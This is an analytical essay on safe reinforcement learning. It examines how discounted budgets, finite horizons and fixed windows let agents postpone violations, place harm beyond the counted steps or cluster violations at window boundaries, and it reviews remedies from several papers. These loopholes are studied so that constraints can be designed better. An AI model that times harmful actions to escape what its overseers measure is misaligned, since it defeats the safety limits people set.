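Many other algorithms improve a policy by estimating a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise or lower a quantity. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards after taking action a. The gradient of the discounted cost measured from step 0 is

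∇J_c = E_π[ Σ_t γ_c^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. To reduce cost, the algorithm moves in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on how costly the action is. The factor γ_c^t appears because the constraint discounts costs from step 0, so an action at step t can affect only costs already discounted by at least γ_c^t.

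Most policy-gradient code omits this factor. Mestres and colleagues omit it too, and they list the omission among the standard techniques that bias their estimates, because the resulting direction is no longer the gradient of the stated objective.

In this case, the bias makes late violations matter more. Suppose an action causes an immediate violation at step 500. With γ_c^t included, its weight in the gradient is 0.0066, so the agent has little incentive to avoid it. Without the factor, the weight is 1, the same as at step 0. The agent in the previous section refrained until step 417 because later costs were discounted more, and omitting γ_c^t removes that effect. Averaging over the states in a replay buffer does much the same, since both approaches start discounting at the step where the agent takes the action.

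Neither approach removes the discounting inside Q_c. If the delivery cart turns into a one-way aisle at step 0 and must therefore cross the pedestrian lane at step 500, the crossing has a weight of only 0.0066 when the algorithm evaluates the turn, with or without γ_c^t. Both approaches also leave the agent with an incentive to postpone a cost that it must incur once, because at every step, crossing later has a lower predicted cost than crossing now. Omitting γ_c^t therefore helps with actions that cause harm quickly, but does little about actions whose harm comes much later.

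The omission may be one reason the robots of Mestres and colleagues were safer than the bounds suggest. Their humanoid made 500 decisions per episode and their drone 1,000. They trained on a discounted cost but reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. They acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured. But their method differs from the theory in several ways, and their experiments do not isolate the effect of the omitted factor.

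### Multipliers that respond to episode totals

An algorithm can also use the reported budget in training through the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost. Tetteh and Fleming note that λ can be updated from the actual costs of recent episodes while the critic predicts discounted cost. If the algorithm compares undiscounted totals with the limit of 25, a policy with 633 violations at the end is far over it, and λ rises until the average total falls.

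On-policy methods, which learn only from runs of the current policy, already have these totals. Off-policy methods can use them too. For example, FSRL updates the multiplier on-policy for SACLagrangian and DDPGLagrangian, which otherwise learn off-policy, because its developers found that off-policy updates of the multiplier can perform poorly.

This feedback limits the total number of violations, but it doesn't necessarily remove the preference for late ones. The agent in the earlier example gains a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for each violation, with γ_r = 0.999 and γ_c = 0.99, in an episode of 1,000 steps. If it optimises the discounted objective exactly and its actions can depend on the step number, then once λ reaches about 6,750, it meets the undiscounted limit by violating only during the last 25 steps. This particular preference disappears when γ_r = γ_c, as in FSRL.

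Using different sums for λ and the critic can also lower the reward. The multiplier enforces a limit on undiscounted cost, while the policy gradient penalises discounted cost. If training converges, the policy can meet the reported limit without earning the highest reward available within it.

Whether the mismatch occurs can depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm. In the original CVPO code, every off-policy method uses the converted limit, including soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. In FSRL, CVPO still uses the converted limit, but soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier updates its multiplier on-policy. A published "SAC-Lagrangian" result could therefore come from either kind of training.

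OQ-SAC, the algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming use to study rare episodes with very high costs, has no such feedback. Its critics predict the distribution of discounted cost, and λ stays fixed for each task, at roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for locomotion. The values differ because locomotion rewards are in the thousands and navigation rewards are in the tens. The reported limit of 25 can influence the agent only through the choice of λ. Tetteh and Fleming also tried a multiplier that responded to costs, but it was unstable in a comparison based on a single training run.

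### What the totals of trained agents reveal

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on five robot tasks, with ten training runs per algorithm. Over the last 20% of training, CVPO's cost was below the limit in at least three-quarters of the results. The on-policy methods in the comparison also met the limit more reliably than the other off-policy methods. CVPO and the other off-policy methods used the same discount factor and trained their cost critics in the same way, so the discount factor does not explain why CVPO did better.

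Tetteh and Fleming found larger violations in three navigation tasks when they ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with new layouts. On the task that all five algorithms attempted, three earned a high reward but had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice the limit. Constrained policy optimization, an on-policy method, had a mean cost of 19 but earned only about a ninth as much reward.

These totals do not show that the agents exploited the low weight that discounting gives to late violations. A policy that spreads 50 violations evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 5, twice the converted limit of 2.5, so a correctly enforced limit would rule it out. The excess could instead come from an inaccurate critic, a poorly adjusted multiplier, or a training limit in the wrong units. To tell whether an agent is exploiting the discount, researchers would also need to know when its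 violations occur in the episode.

The mean undiscounted cost can also hide differences between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the limit. They therefore also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the trained navigation policies, this ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Even the policy with a mean cost of 19 averaged 139 in its worst 10% of episodes.

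They then tried stricter constraints on navigation tasks with many hazards. In one variant, the agent could observe its remaining budget, which fell by c_t/25 of the original at each step without discounting, and a penalty replaced its reward once the budget ran out. Other variants adjusted λ to the worst recent episodes or trained the critic to predict the upper end of the cost distribution. None brought the average cost of the worst episodes within the limit, and the reward collapsed as the constraints became stricter. Tracking the budget without discounting was therefore not enough to prevent episodes with very high costs in these tasks.

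In two locomotion tasks, however, several methods met the limit in the worst episodes without losing most of their reward. These included ordinary Lagrangian methods that Tetteh and Fleming trained with a lower budget than they used for evaluation. Safe episodes could earn a high reward in these tasks, whereas in the navigation tasks they were rare or earned little reward.

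## Why a plan under a discounted budget can change midway

For the agent that can refrain or violate at every step, with γ_r = 0.999, γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 1, the best plan is to refrain until step 459 and then violate forever, apart from a possible violation at step 458. If its operators make it plan again at step 459, with the same task and the same budget of 1, its best plan is to refrain for another 459 steps. The agent drops its original plan just as the violations were about to start, even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that was optimal when the agent made it is no longer optimal when the agent faces the same problem again at a later state.

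An agent that only maximises discounted reward has no reason to change its plan midway. Discounting from the start rather than from step t multiplies all rewards after step t by the same extra factor, γ_r^t, which doesn't change which plan is best. The rest of an optimal plan is therefore optimal from whatever state the agent reaches, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) describes this consistency as the backbone of dynamic programming, the family of methods that work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

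A cost constraint can violate the principle even without discounting, because it limits the average cost over lucky and unlucky outcomes. Discounting the budget can also violate it, as can using different discount factors for reward and cost. These three causes have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

### When the budget is an average over luck

The standard example comes from Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Chong, Miller and Adaska work through its numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The constraint is undiscounted and limits the expected long-run fraction of time spent in bad states to 0.125.

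From the initial state x, the process is equally likely to take either of two branches. On one, it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. The other leads to a state y, where the agent makes the only decision in the problem. From then on, action a earns $10 per step, while action b earns $20 per step but spends 0.1 of the time in bad states.

Planning from x, the agent has to rule out b and plan to take a, because with b the expected fraction would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. But if the problem started at y, b would be allowed, since 0.1 is below 0.125, and it would earn twice as much. The best plan from x therefore stops being the best once the agent reaches y.

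Haviv's example depends on the process being multichain, which means that it can settle in one of several parts of the system with no way to move between them. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) observes that safe reinforcement learning often has this structure by definition. If an agent has to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region, the process can end up permanently in either one. The paper recasts the problem as a zero-sum game and gives a learning algorithm for the Lagrangian, which combines the objective with the constraint weighted by a multiplier.

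Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Suppose the agent reaches y with probability p, and the expected cost on the other branches is w. To keep the overall average within d, the expected cost from y onwards can be at most

(d − (1 − p)w) / p.

In Haviv's example, this limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. Action b breaks it and action a meets it, so the original plan is still the best for the modified problem. In Chong and colleagues' terms, the process has "spent" 0.075 of the constraint on its way from x to y.

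They also prove, under some technical conditions, that the Lagrange multiplier λ found at the start still satisfies the Bellman equation at every state the plan can reach. Suppose action a leads to bad states 0.05 of the time, the most the limit allows. Any λ above 200 then makes a better than b, whether the agent is planning at x or has reached y. If someone solves the problem again from y with a limit of 0.125, the limit no longer binds, λ falls to zero and the agent switches to b. So in this example, an agent trained with a multiplier will keep to its plan as long as nobody adjusts the multiplier midway.

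Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept their answer. At y, the agent has avoided the bad branch, yet that branch is the only reason it can't take b. They quote the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's definition of time consistency, under which optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

The changed limit can also become far too loose. In Chong and colleagues' "squander or save" example, a person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or not. The expected fraction of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. A loser is broke 0.4 of the time with the yacht and 0.2 without it, so the plan has to rule the yacht out. The winner's limit is then (0.3 − (1 − ε) × 0.2)/ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε. With a 1% chance of winning, this limit is 10.2, but a fraction of time cannot exceed 1, so the winner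 faces no constraint. The winner can squander everything because winning was so unlikely that it barely affects the average. Chong and colleagues stress that being richer is not the reason.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the limit. Suppose 0.125 is a cap on the average for a fleet of a thousand carts, and half of them end up on Haviv's bad branch by chance. Holding the other half to 0.05 then keeps the fleet within its cap. But if the limit is a standard for each cart's behavior, it makes little sense to be stricter with one cart because another landed on the bad branch, and even less to leave a cart unconstrained because its situation is rare.

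### Constraints that hold on every branch

Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run fraction of time in bad states to stay within the limit with probability 1, not just on average. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied such constraints for long-run average cost. A policy that meets a sample-path constraint from the initial state also meets it from every state it can reach, so the limit never has to change along the way.

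The sample-path constraint works well for the lottery, because the winner may no longer squander the money, however unlikely the win was. In a variant that Chong and colleagues call "yacht or not", winners and losers both decide whether to buy a yacht. The constraint stops losers from buying one, since they would go broke too often, but allows winners to, since they can afford it.

In Haviv's example, however, no policy satisfies the sample-path constraint. Half the time, the process enters the branch with a bad-state frequency of 0.2, which the agent can't prevent. Haviv acknowledged this but didn't resolve it. Chong and colleagues suggest imposing the constraint only on outcomes that the agent's decisions affect, which here means the parts of the system that follow a and b. The agent then takes b, which is optimal from both x and y.

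That solves the inconsistency but creates a problem that Chong and colleagues don't dwell on. With b, the expected fraction of time in bad states is again 0.15, which is above the original limit. If the limit was a cap on total harm, leaving out the uncontrolled branch violates it.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) looks for a compromise in problems where the agent can't observe the state directly. In one example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. The terrain in tunnel A may damage its wheels, and the limit on expected cost is 5. In a simplified version without discounting, the rover heads for tunnel A and then gets one of two equally likely readings. The expected cost of going through A is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. Going through A regardless of the reading has an expected cost of 5 and an expected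 reward of 12, which makes it optimal. Choosing tunnel B from the start also has a cost of 5 but a reward of only 10.

So on half of its runs, the optimal rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though it could still choose a lower-cost alternative within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover replans after a bad reading with its unspent budget of 5, it turns away from A. But it then does worse overall than if it had chosen B at the start, because the detour towards A was only worthwhile if the rover was going to enter the tunnel.

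In a simulation of this, a planning algorithm called CGCP earned an average reward of 12.0 when it followed its original plan, and the expected cost exceeded the remaining budget in 51% of runs. Replanning at every step with an updated budget eliminated these violations but lowered the average reward to 6.1, well below the 10 that the rover could have earned by choosing B.

Re-planning lowered the average reward in five of the six test problems. It also lowered the violation rate in five, but in a small version of RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover collects rock samples, the rate rose from 51% to 78%. The algorithms computed their policies from a known model of the environment, so the results show what near-optimal planners do under an average constraint, not what agents learn by trial and error.

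To fix this, Ho and colleagues require that, after every possible history of actions and observations, the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost stays within the budget. A low cost on one history can then no longer offset a high cost on another. They prove that Bellman's principle holds again once the agent keeps track of its remaining budget, and that the agent never needs to randomise. Their algorithm had no violations in any of the six problems. In a larger version of the tunnel problem, it earned 1.03, compared with 1.61 for CGCP. Like the sample-path constraint, however, theirs allows no policy if an unavoidable branch has a cost above the budget.

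### How an unspent budget grows

In the lottery example, the limit for a winner was loose because the winner's branch had a small weight in the average. Discounting loosens the limit on late steps in the same way, by giving them a small weight. A branch with a 1% chance multiplies any slack in the limit by 100. With γ_c = 0.99, discounting multiplies the unspent budget by about 101 by step 459, which every agent reaches if it keeps running.

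To see why, write the discounted constraint as it looks from step t. The agent has already used part of the budget d, so its future costs have to satisfy

Σ_{k ≥ t} γ_c^k c_k ≤ d − Σ_{k < t} γ_c^k c_k.

All the weights on the left are at most γ_c^t. Dividing both sides by γ_c^t gives the next cost a weight of 1, just as at step 0. The right-hand side becomes the remaining budget in the units of step t:

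z_t = (d − Σ_{k < t} γ_c^k c_k) / γ_c^t.

At the next step, the agent has paid c_t and the unit has shrunk by another factor of γ_c, so

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c,  with z_0 = d.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula and adds z_t to the state that the agent observes. Nothing else about the past matters for the constraint, because z_{t+1} depends only on z_t and the current cost. Ho and colleagues derive the same recursion, but with the expected cost of each action instead of the observed cost.

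Dividing by γ_c at each step makes an unused budget grow. At γ_c = 0.99, it grows by about 1% per step, so a budget of 1 becomes 2.7 by step 100 and about 101 by step 459. From then on, the agent can commit a violation at every step without running out. Even a remaining budget of exactly 100 is enough for this, since (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100.

More generally, a remaining budget of z_t allows a constant rate of z_t(1 − γ_c) violations per step, forever. At step 0, a budget of 1 allows a rate of 1%. After 100 steps without a violation, it allows 2.7%, and after 459 steps it allows 100%. If a designer chose the budget to allow a rate of 1%, the limit becomes looser than intended with each step the agent takes without a violation.

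### Old budgets and new ones

An agent's action at step 459 therefore depends on which budget it uses when it plans. It can keep its original plan, plan again and carry z_t forward, or plan again with a fresh budget, like a cart that reboots at the start of each shift.

The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 steps for γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 1. The count excludes the possible violation at step 458, where the agent would choose at random whether to violate. The patient agent has γ_r = 0.999 and prefers to violate late. The impatient agent has γ_r = 0.95 and uses its whole budget on a violation at the first opportunity.

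| What the agent does | Patient agent | Impatient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to its plan from step 0 | 9,541 | 1 |
| Plans again at every step, carrying z_t forward | 9,541 | 1 |
| Gets a fresh budget every 1,000 steps | 5,410 | 10 |
| Gets a fresh budget every 500 steps | 820 | 20 |
| Gets a fresh budget every 100 steps | 0 | 100 |
| Gets a fresh budget at every step | 0 | 10,000 |

With a fresh budget every 500 steps, the patient agent refrains for 459 steps, violates for 41, then begins again. Over the 10,000 steps it receives 20 budgets but commits less than a tenth as many violations as the agent that received only one. Its discounted cost measured from step 0 is 0.34, which is below the original budget. Resetting makes the constraint stricter because the fresh budget of 1 replaces an old one that had grown to about 100. If resets come at least every 459 steps, the agent never violates,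 because each reset comes before the violations it had planned.

The impatient agent has already used up its budget before each reset, so the new budget allows another violation. If the budget resets at every step, the agent violates the constraint at every step, and its discounted cost from step 0 is 100 times the budget. Frequent resets are therefore safe for one agent but let the other far exceed its original budget, although the two differ only in how they discount reward.

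In the table, carrying z_t forward gives the same numbers as committing, because nothing in the example is random. With randomness, the results can differ. Suppose the impatient agent has a budget of only 0.5, and the constraint limits its expected cost. Its best plan is to violate at step 0 with a probability of 0.5 and then refrain forever. But if it refrains at step 0, an agent that carries its budget forward has 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 left at step 1. It plans again and violates with a probability of 0.505, and it repeats this process at each step until it violates. Its expected discounted cost is 0.99, almost twice the budget.

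The error comes from counting the lucky outcome of the toss twice. The original constraint already offset it against the unlucky outcome, and the carried budget then lets the agent use it to justify more risk. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by requiring the remaining budget to stay non-negative on every trajectory. An agent with a budget of 0.5 then cannot take any chance, however small, of a violation with a cost of 1. The constraint of Ho and colleagues also rules out the gamble.

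Neither constraint stops the budget from growing. After 69 steps without a cost, the budget of 0.5 has grown to 1, enough to allow a violation with probability 1. An agent with a budget of 1 can still wait until step 459 and then violate the constraint at every step without its remaining budget ever becoming negative. Carrying z_t forward makes the plan consistent over time, but the plan still exploits the discount.

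### When the two discount factors differ

Suppose now that there is no budget to carry over or reset, only a fixed weight λ on cost. If cost and reward have the same discount factor, their relative weight stays constant and the agent has no reason to change its plan. If the factors differ, the weight of cost relative to reward at step t is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t. For λ = 2, γ_r = 0.999 and γ_c = 0.99, this weight falls from 2 at step 0 to just under 1 at step 77. If each violation earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, the agent plans to refrain for 77 steps and violate from then on. If it replans at step 77 with the weight back at 2, it decides to refrain for 77 more steps.

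This changing weight on cost is why optimal policies for objectives with several discount factors depend on time. Feinberg and Shwartz add the step number to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. Carmon (2007) writes out the construction in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. It keeps the largest discount factor and multiplies each part of the objective that has a smaller one by a ratio like (γ_c/γ_r)^t. The agent then needs to know only the current state and the step number. When all the parts form one weighted sum, as they do with a fixed λ, it doesn't need to randomise either. The plan stays consistent unless the step count is reset partway through.

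If there are finitely many states and actions, the plan eventually stops depending on time, because the part with the largest discount factor comes to outweigh the rest. Carmon gives a formula for a step by which this must have happened. In the example, refraining once loses a reward of 1, and cost can total at most 2 × 100 = 200. The product 200 × (0.99/0.999)^t first falls below 1 at step 586. The agent actually switches at step 77, so the formula gives an upper limit, not a prediction.

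With infinitely many states or actions, the smallest loss from a wrong action can be zero, and the formula then gives no finite step. Carmon also constructs a steadily decreasing, non-exponential discount function for which no optimal policy settles into a fixed rule.

To keep the computation feasible, Dolgov and Durfee allow only stationary policies. This removes the dependence on time but doesn't guarantee consistency. The optimal policy in Haviv's example is already stationary and deterministic, and it still stops being optimal at y.

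### Commitment or consistent planning

The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in 1955, long before it came up in safe reinforcement learning. He looked at people whose preferences about the future change as the future gets closer. Following Strotz, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo describe three kinds of agent. A pre-committed agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. A naive agent keeps making new plans and assumes each time that it will follow the latest one. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will want to change its mind and chooses only plans that it will carry out.

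In the table above, the agent that commits to its first plan is pre-committed, and the agents with fresh budgets are naive. For example, the patient agent with a fresh budget every 100 steps plans to start violating the constraint at step 459 of each plan, but it starts a new plan after step 99, so it never violates the constraint.

Strotz's approach to sophisticated planning, which he called consistent planning, treats the agent at different times as different players in a game. The solution is an equilibrium policy. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a policy where, at every state, the agent cannot gain by acting differently for one step and then returning to the policy.

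In the example with λ = 2, the test is easy to apply because the action at one step has no effect on later ones. At every step, violating immediately brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, so the agent refrains. The equilibrium policy therefore never violates and has a value of 0. Evaluated from step 0, committing to violate from step 77 onwards would have a value of 834, and violating from the start would have a value of 800. Consistent planning is thus much worse by the agent's own measure, though a designer who cares about the violations would still prefer it.

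By the same test, a sophisticated agent with a fresh budget of 1 at every step has no deterministic equilibrium policy. The discounted cost from each step onwards, including the cost of what the agent will do later, must be at most 1. The agent can stay within this budget after a violation now only if it never commits another. But if it were never going to commit another, a violation at the next step would also fit the budget, so it would commit one then.

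If the agent can randomise, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which it violates with a probability of 1% at every step. The expected discounted cost from the next step onwards is then 1, which counts as 0.99 at the current step and leaves 0.01 of the budget for that step. Over 10,000 steps, both the patient and the impatient agent commit about 100 violations. A designer would also expect this 1% rate from a budget of 1 with γ_c = 0.99, and here the agent can't raise it by waiting.

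Bayraktar and colleagues find a similar need for randomisation in a setting with no cost constraint and discount functions of almost any shape. Equilibrium policies that don't randomise can fail to exist, but randomised ones always exist under fairly general conditions. Randomisation brings no such benefit when discounting is exponential. To prove that randomised equilibria exist, they reward the agent for acting unpredictably, which makes an equilibrium easier to find, then let this bonus shrink to zero.

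Committed agents need much less randomisation. The patient agent that commits to its plan randomises only once, whereas the equilibrium agent here does so infinitely often over a single run. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* points out that a randomised stationary policy may have to do this.

Bayraktar and colleagues criticise several reinforcement learning papers for computing optimal policies under non-exponential discounting without noticing that an agent that re-optimised later would abandon them. This objection matters less for a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, because it keeps following the policy it learned without re-checking whether that policy is still optimal. The objection does apply to controllers that compute a new plan every few steps and to agents that keep learning during use, so the budget in each new plan is part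 of their safety specification.

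## Harm that falls after the last counted step

A finite horizon gives no weight to harm after its last step, whereas discounting still gives late harm a small weight. Suppose the constraint counts steps 0 to T − 1, and an action causes harm D steps later. An action at step t adds to the counted cost only if t + D ≤ T − 1, so the constraint misses the harm from the last D actions of the episode. A budget of zero prevents endless late violations under discounting, but it doesn't prevent this uncounted harm.

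If harm occurs 50 steps after the action that causes it, the harm from the last 50 actions of an episode is not counted. Those actions make up 5% of a 1,000-step episode and 25% of a 200-step episode. Shortening episodes to save computation, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore increases the share of actions whose harm is not counted, even though it reduces the effect of discounting.

### A fast car and a worn gearbox

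Suppose a car is 100 metres from a wall and moving at its top speed of 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Its reward is the distance it covers, and a collision has a cost of 1. The car makes ten decisions per second, and the episode ends after 99 steps, or 9.9 seconds.

The optimal agent never brakes. It finishes the episode 1 metre from the wall at full speed, with a total cost of zero. Even if it then braked as hard as possible, it would hit the wall at about 9.5 metres per second. An agent that begins to brake at step 90, the last step at which it can still stop in time, covers 97 metres by the end of the episode, only 2 metres less than the optimal agent.

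*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. The car enters such a state just after step 90, and the constraint records nothing because the collision comes too late to be counted. The paper assumes that a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, of entering an irrecoverable state. For a car, H* is at most the time it takes to stop, which here is 20 steps.

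Slow damage can take much longer to appear. Suppose gentle use of a gearbox adds 1 unit of wear per step, while hard use adds 3 and earns more reward. The gearbox fails at 2,000 units. If every episode lasts 500 steps and starts with a new gearbox, hard use throughout adds only 1,500 units, so no episode includes a failure. A constraint on failures would therefore miss the wear from all 500 actions, not just those near the end. In continuous operation, the gearbox would fail at step 667 under hard use and at step 2,000 under gentle use.

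A constraint may count only part of a harm that continues after the episode ends. Suppose an action opens a leak that incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, and the agent has an undiscounted cost budget of 25 over a 1,000-step episode. The agent can open the leak with 25 steps left and stay within budget, even if the leak then continues for years.

### What the agent has to know

A policy can save harmful actions for the end of an episode only if it has information about how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with its "Last Moment" problem. At each step, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can't leave the trap, and every step inside has a penalty of 1. In an episode of T steps, the best policy waits for T − 1 steps and jumps at the last one, so the episode ends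 before the first penalty. If the episode has at least three steps, a policy without information about the time does best by never jumping. If the penalty were treated as a separate cost, jumping at the last step would satisfy even a budget of zero.

Pardo and colleagues also found end-of-episode behavior in a trained agent. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, in 300-step episodes. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to dive forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish". They note that the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued. An agent trained with the same algorithm but without the time input didn't learn to dive. The task had no cost constraint, so the experiment shows that training can produce such behavior, but not that agents use it to get around a cost budget.

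In another of their tasks, a car waits in a queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving forward. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose the car stays put in the other 10% of overtaking attempts and is now one place from the exit. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. The trained agent that could observe the remaining time learned to take more risk as time ran out.

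The agent takes this risk because its only penalty for a collision is losing future reward, and little of that remains near the end of the episode. A separate cost for collisions would help here because they happen immediately and the constraint would count them, but it wouldn't help when the episode ends with the car still approaching a wall.

As with discounted costs, leaving the clock out of the agent's input is only a partial safeguard. Other observations, such as how far the robot has travelled, can reveal the time, and a policy with memory may be able to track it.

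Even a policy with no information about time can favour delayed harm. Suppose it takes a harmful action with probability p at every step of a T-step episode, and each such action produces a cost of 1 after D steps. The expected counted cost is p(T − D). The table shows what a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows.

| Delay before the harm | Highest permitted p | Expected harmful actions per episode |
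|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 25 |
| 500 steps | 5% | 50 |
| 900 steps | 25% | 250 |
| 975 steps or more | 100% | 1,000 |

If two actions earn the same reward and do the same harm, this constraint favours the one whose harm takes longer to appear. The gearbox is an extreme case, because hard use never causes a failure within the window.

### A trap just outside the window

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove that this problem can arise when agents learn from recorded data and evaluate only short segments of each episode, a common way to make long tasks easier to learn.

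In their construction, the agent passes through states s_0 to s_{H+1} in order. In each state from s_0 to s_H, it chooses between a greedy action with a reward of 1 and a patient action with no reward. Both actions lead to the next state, but a single greedy action permanently sets a flag. If the flag is set when the agent leaves the last state, the agent enters a trap with a penalty of M, where M is greater than H + 1. Otherwise it ends with no penalty. The learner counts only the rewards from steps 0 to H, which leaves out the penalty.

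A policy can be optimal for the truncated objective and arbitrarily bad for the true one. The policy that always chooses the greedy action earns H + 1 within the window, the most any policy can earn there. Its true return is H + 1 − M, which is negative, while the patient policy gets 0. For H = 9 and M = 1,000, the greedy policy scores 10 in the window and −990 overall. M can be as large as we like, so the loss has no upper limit.

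This loophole comes from the objective, not from an error in learning. The proposition shows that such tasks exist, not that they are common, and Nidadala and Guthi give no experiments. Their penalty is part of the reward, but the argument also applies to a constraint if M becomes a separate cost. Both policies then have a counted cost of zero, so no budget can rule out the greedy one.

The greedy policy takes the same action in every state, so it doesn't need to track the time step. Replanning at each step with a window of the same length doesn't help either. At s_0, the penalty is still outside the window, so the agent acts greedily and sets the flag, which makes the penalty unavoidable by the time it enters the window.

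Splitting recorded data into segments can also hide the link between an action and its harm. In a second construction by Nidadala and Guthi, the first action determines how the episode ends, but the learner sees only segments that begin after that action and stop before the ending. These segments are identical whichever action the agent took, so the learner can't tell which action was better. Nidadala and Guthi conclude that shortening the horizon is safe only under strong conditions, for example if the truncated objective ranks policies in the same order as the full one.

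### Budgets that renew

If the process keeps running, a designer can divide time into fixed windows and give each one a budget d. Delayed harm is then counted in a later window. But an agent that plans only to the end of the current window will ignore that harm, and can begin the next window with costs it can no longer avoid.

Fixed windows also allow violations to cluster at a boundary. With a budget of 25 violations per 1,000 steps, an agent can violate the constraint at every step from 975 to 1,024. These 50 consecutive violations stay within budget because 25 fall before the new window starts at step 1,000 and 25 fall after. A stretch as long as one window overlaps at most two windows, so it can contain at most 2d violations, where d is the budget per window.

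Online services have the same problem when they limit each client's requests. Scrimba's *fixed window counters*, a programming guide, describes a test in which a fixed-window limit of 100 let through 200 requests across a window boundary. An exact sliding window let through 100, and an approximate one let through 101. According to the guide, an attacker can infer the window length by watching when the limit resets. An agent that observes its remaining budget could learn the window length in the same way.

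A sliding window limits the cost of every stretch of w consecutive steps, wherever it begins. The Flight Safety Foundation describes such a rule for pilots, who may fly no more than 100 hours in "any 672 consecutive hours", or 28 days. With fixed 28-day periods, this limit alone would allow 200 hours within 28 days.

A sliding window takes more memory than a fixed one. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, a guide to the rate-limiting software library limits, recommends fixed windows where memory is scarce and occasional bursts are acceptable. An agent with a fixed window needs to know only its remaining budget and the time until the next reset. With a sliding window, it also has to know when its recent costs will drop out. If each violation has a cost of 1, the times of the last d violations are enough.

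*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) covers the general case, in which every block of w consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set. It treats the last w − 1 actions as the agent's state. One application is a system that sends queries to different language models and must stay within a resource budget over every window.

An agent can stay within the limit in every window so far and still have no permitted next action. For example, a cart limited to one lane crossing per ten steps could cross into an aisle that forces it to cross back after five. Hosseini and colleagues therefore restrict the agent to viable histories. A history is viable for n steps if some permitted action leads to a history that is viable for n − 1 steps. This check works backwards from the end of the task, where any history counts as viable. A sliding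 window thus prevents clusters at internal boundaries, but the last action can still leave the agent with no permitted way to continue.

### Charging for the final state

One remedy is to add a terminal cost, which depends on the state at the end of the episode. The ideal terminal cost is V_c(s_T), the expected future cost from the final state s_T. The constraint then becomes

E_π[ Σ_{t<T} c_t + V_c(s_T) ] ≤ d.

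This equals the constraint without a time limit if V_c is correct. For the gearbox, a simple version would count each unit of wear as 1/2,000 of a failure. Hard use for 500 steps would then have a cost of 0.75 and gentle use a cost of 0.25, although neither causes a failure during the episode.

Energy planning has a harmless version of the problem. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) explains that an optimal plan for a battery normally leaves it empty at the end of the planning period, because any leftover energy could have reduced costs earlier. Requiring a certain final charge, or putting a price on it, prevents this.

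*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) describes a way to calculate such a price. The method first solves the problem with no value for leftover energy. It then uses the resulting value of each starting charge as the value of the same charge at the end, and repeats this until the policy stops changing. In an informal test, the battery was no longer forced to empty at the end. The method suits a process that repeats from one period to the next. For cost, however, the first pass must include some of the delayed harm. If the window is so short that every state appears to have zero future cost, every later pass will also return zero.

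*How long is long enough?* (2024) gives a test of whether a planning window for a storage device is long enough for the early decisions. The test solves the problem twice, once with the lowest possible final charge and once with the highest. The paper proves that if both solutions have the same charge at the end of the period for which decisions are needed now, information from beyond the window can't change those decisions. Agreement between two extreme cases would prove much less for a robot whose final state has many dimensions.

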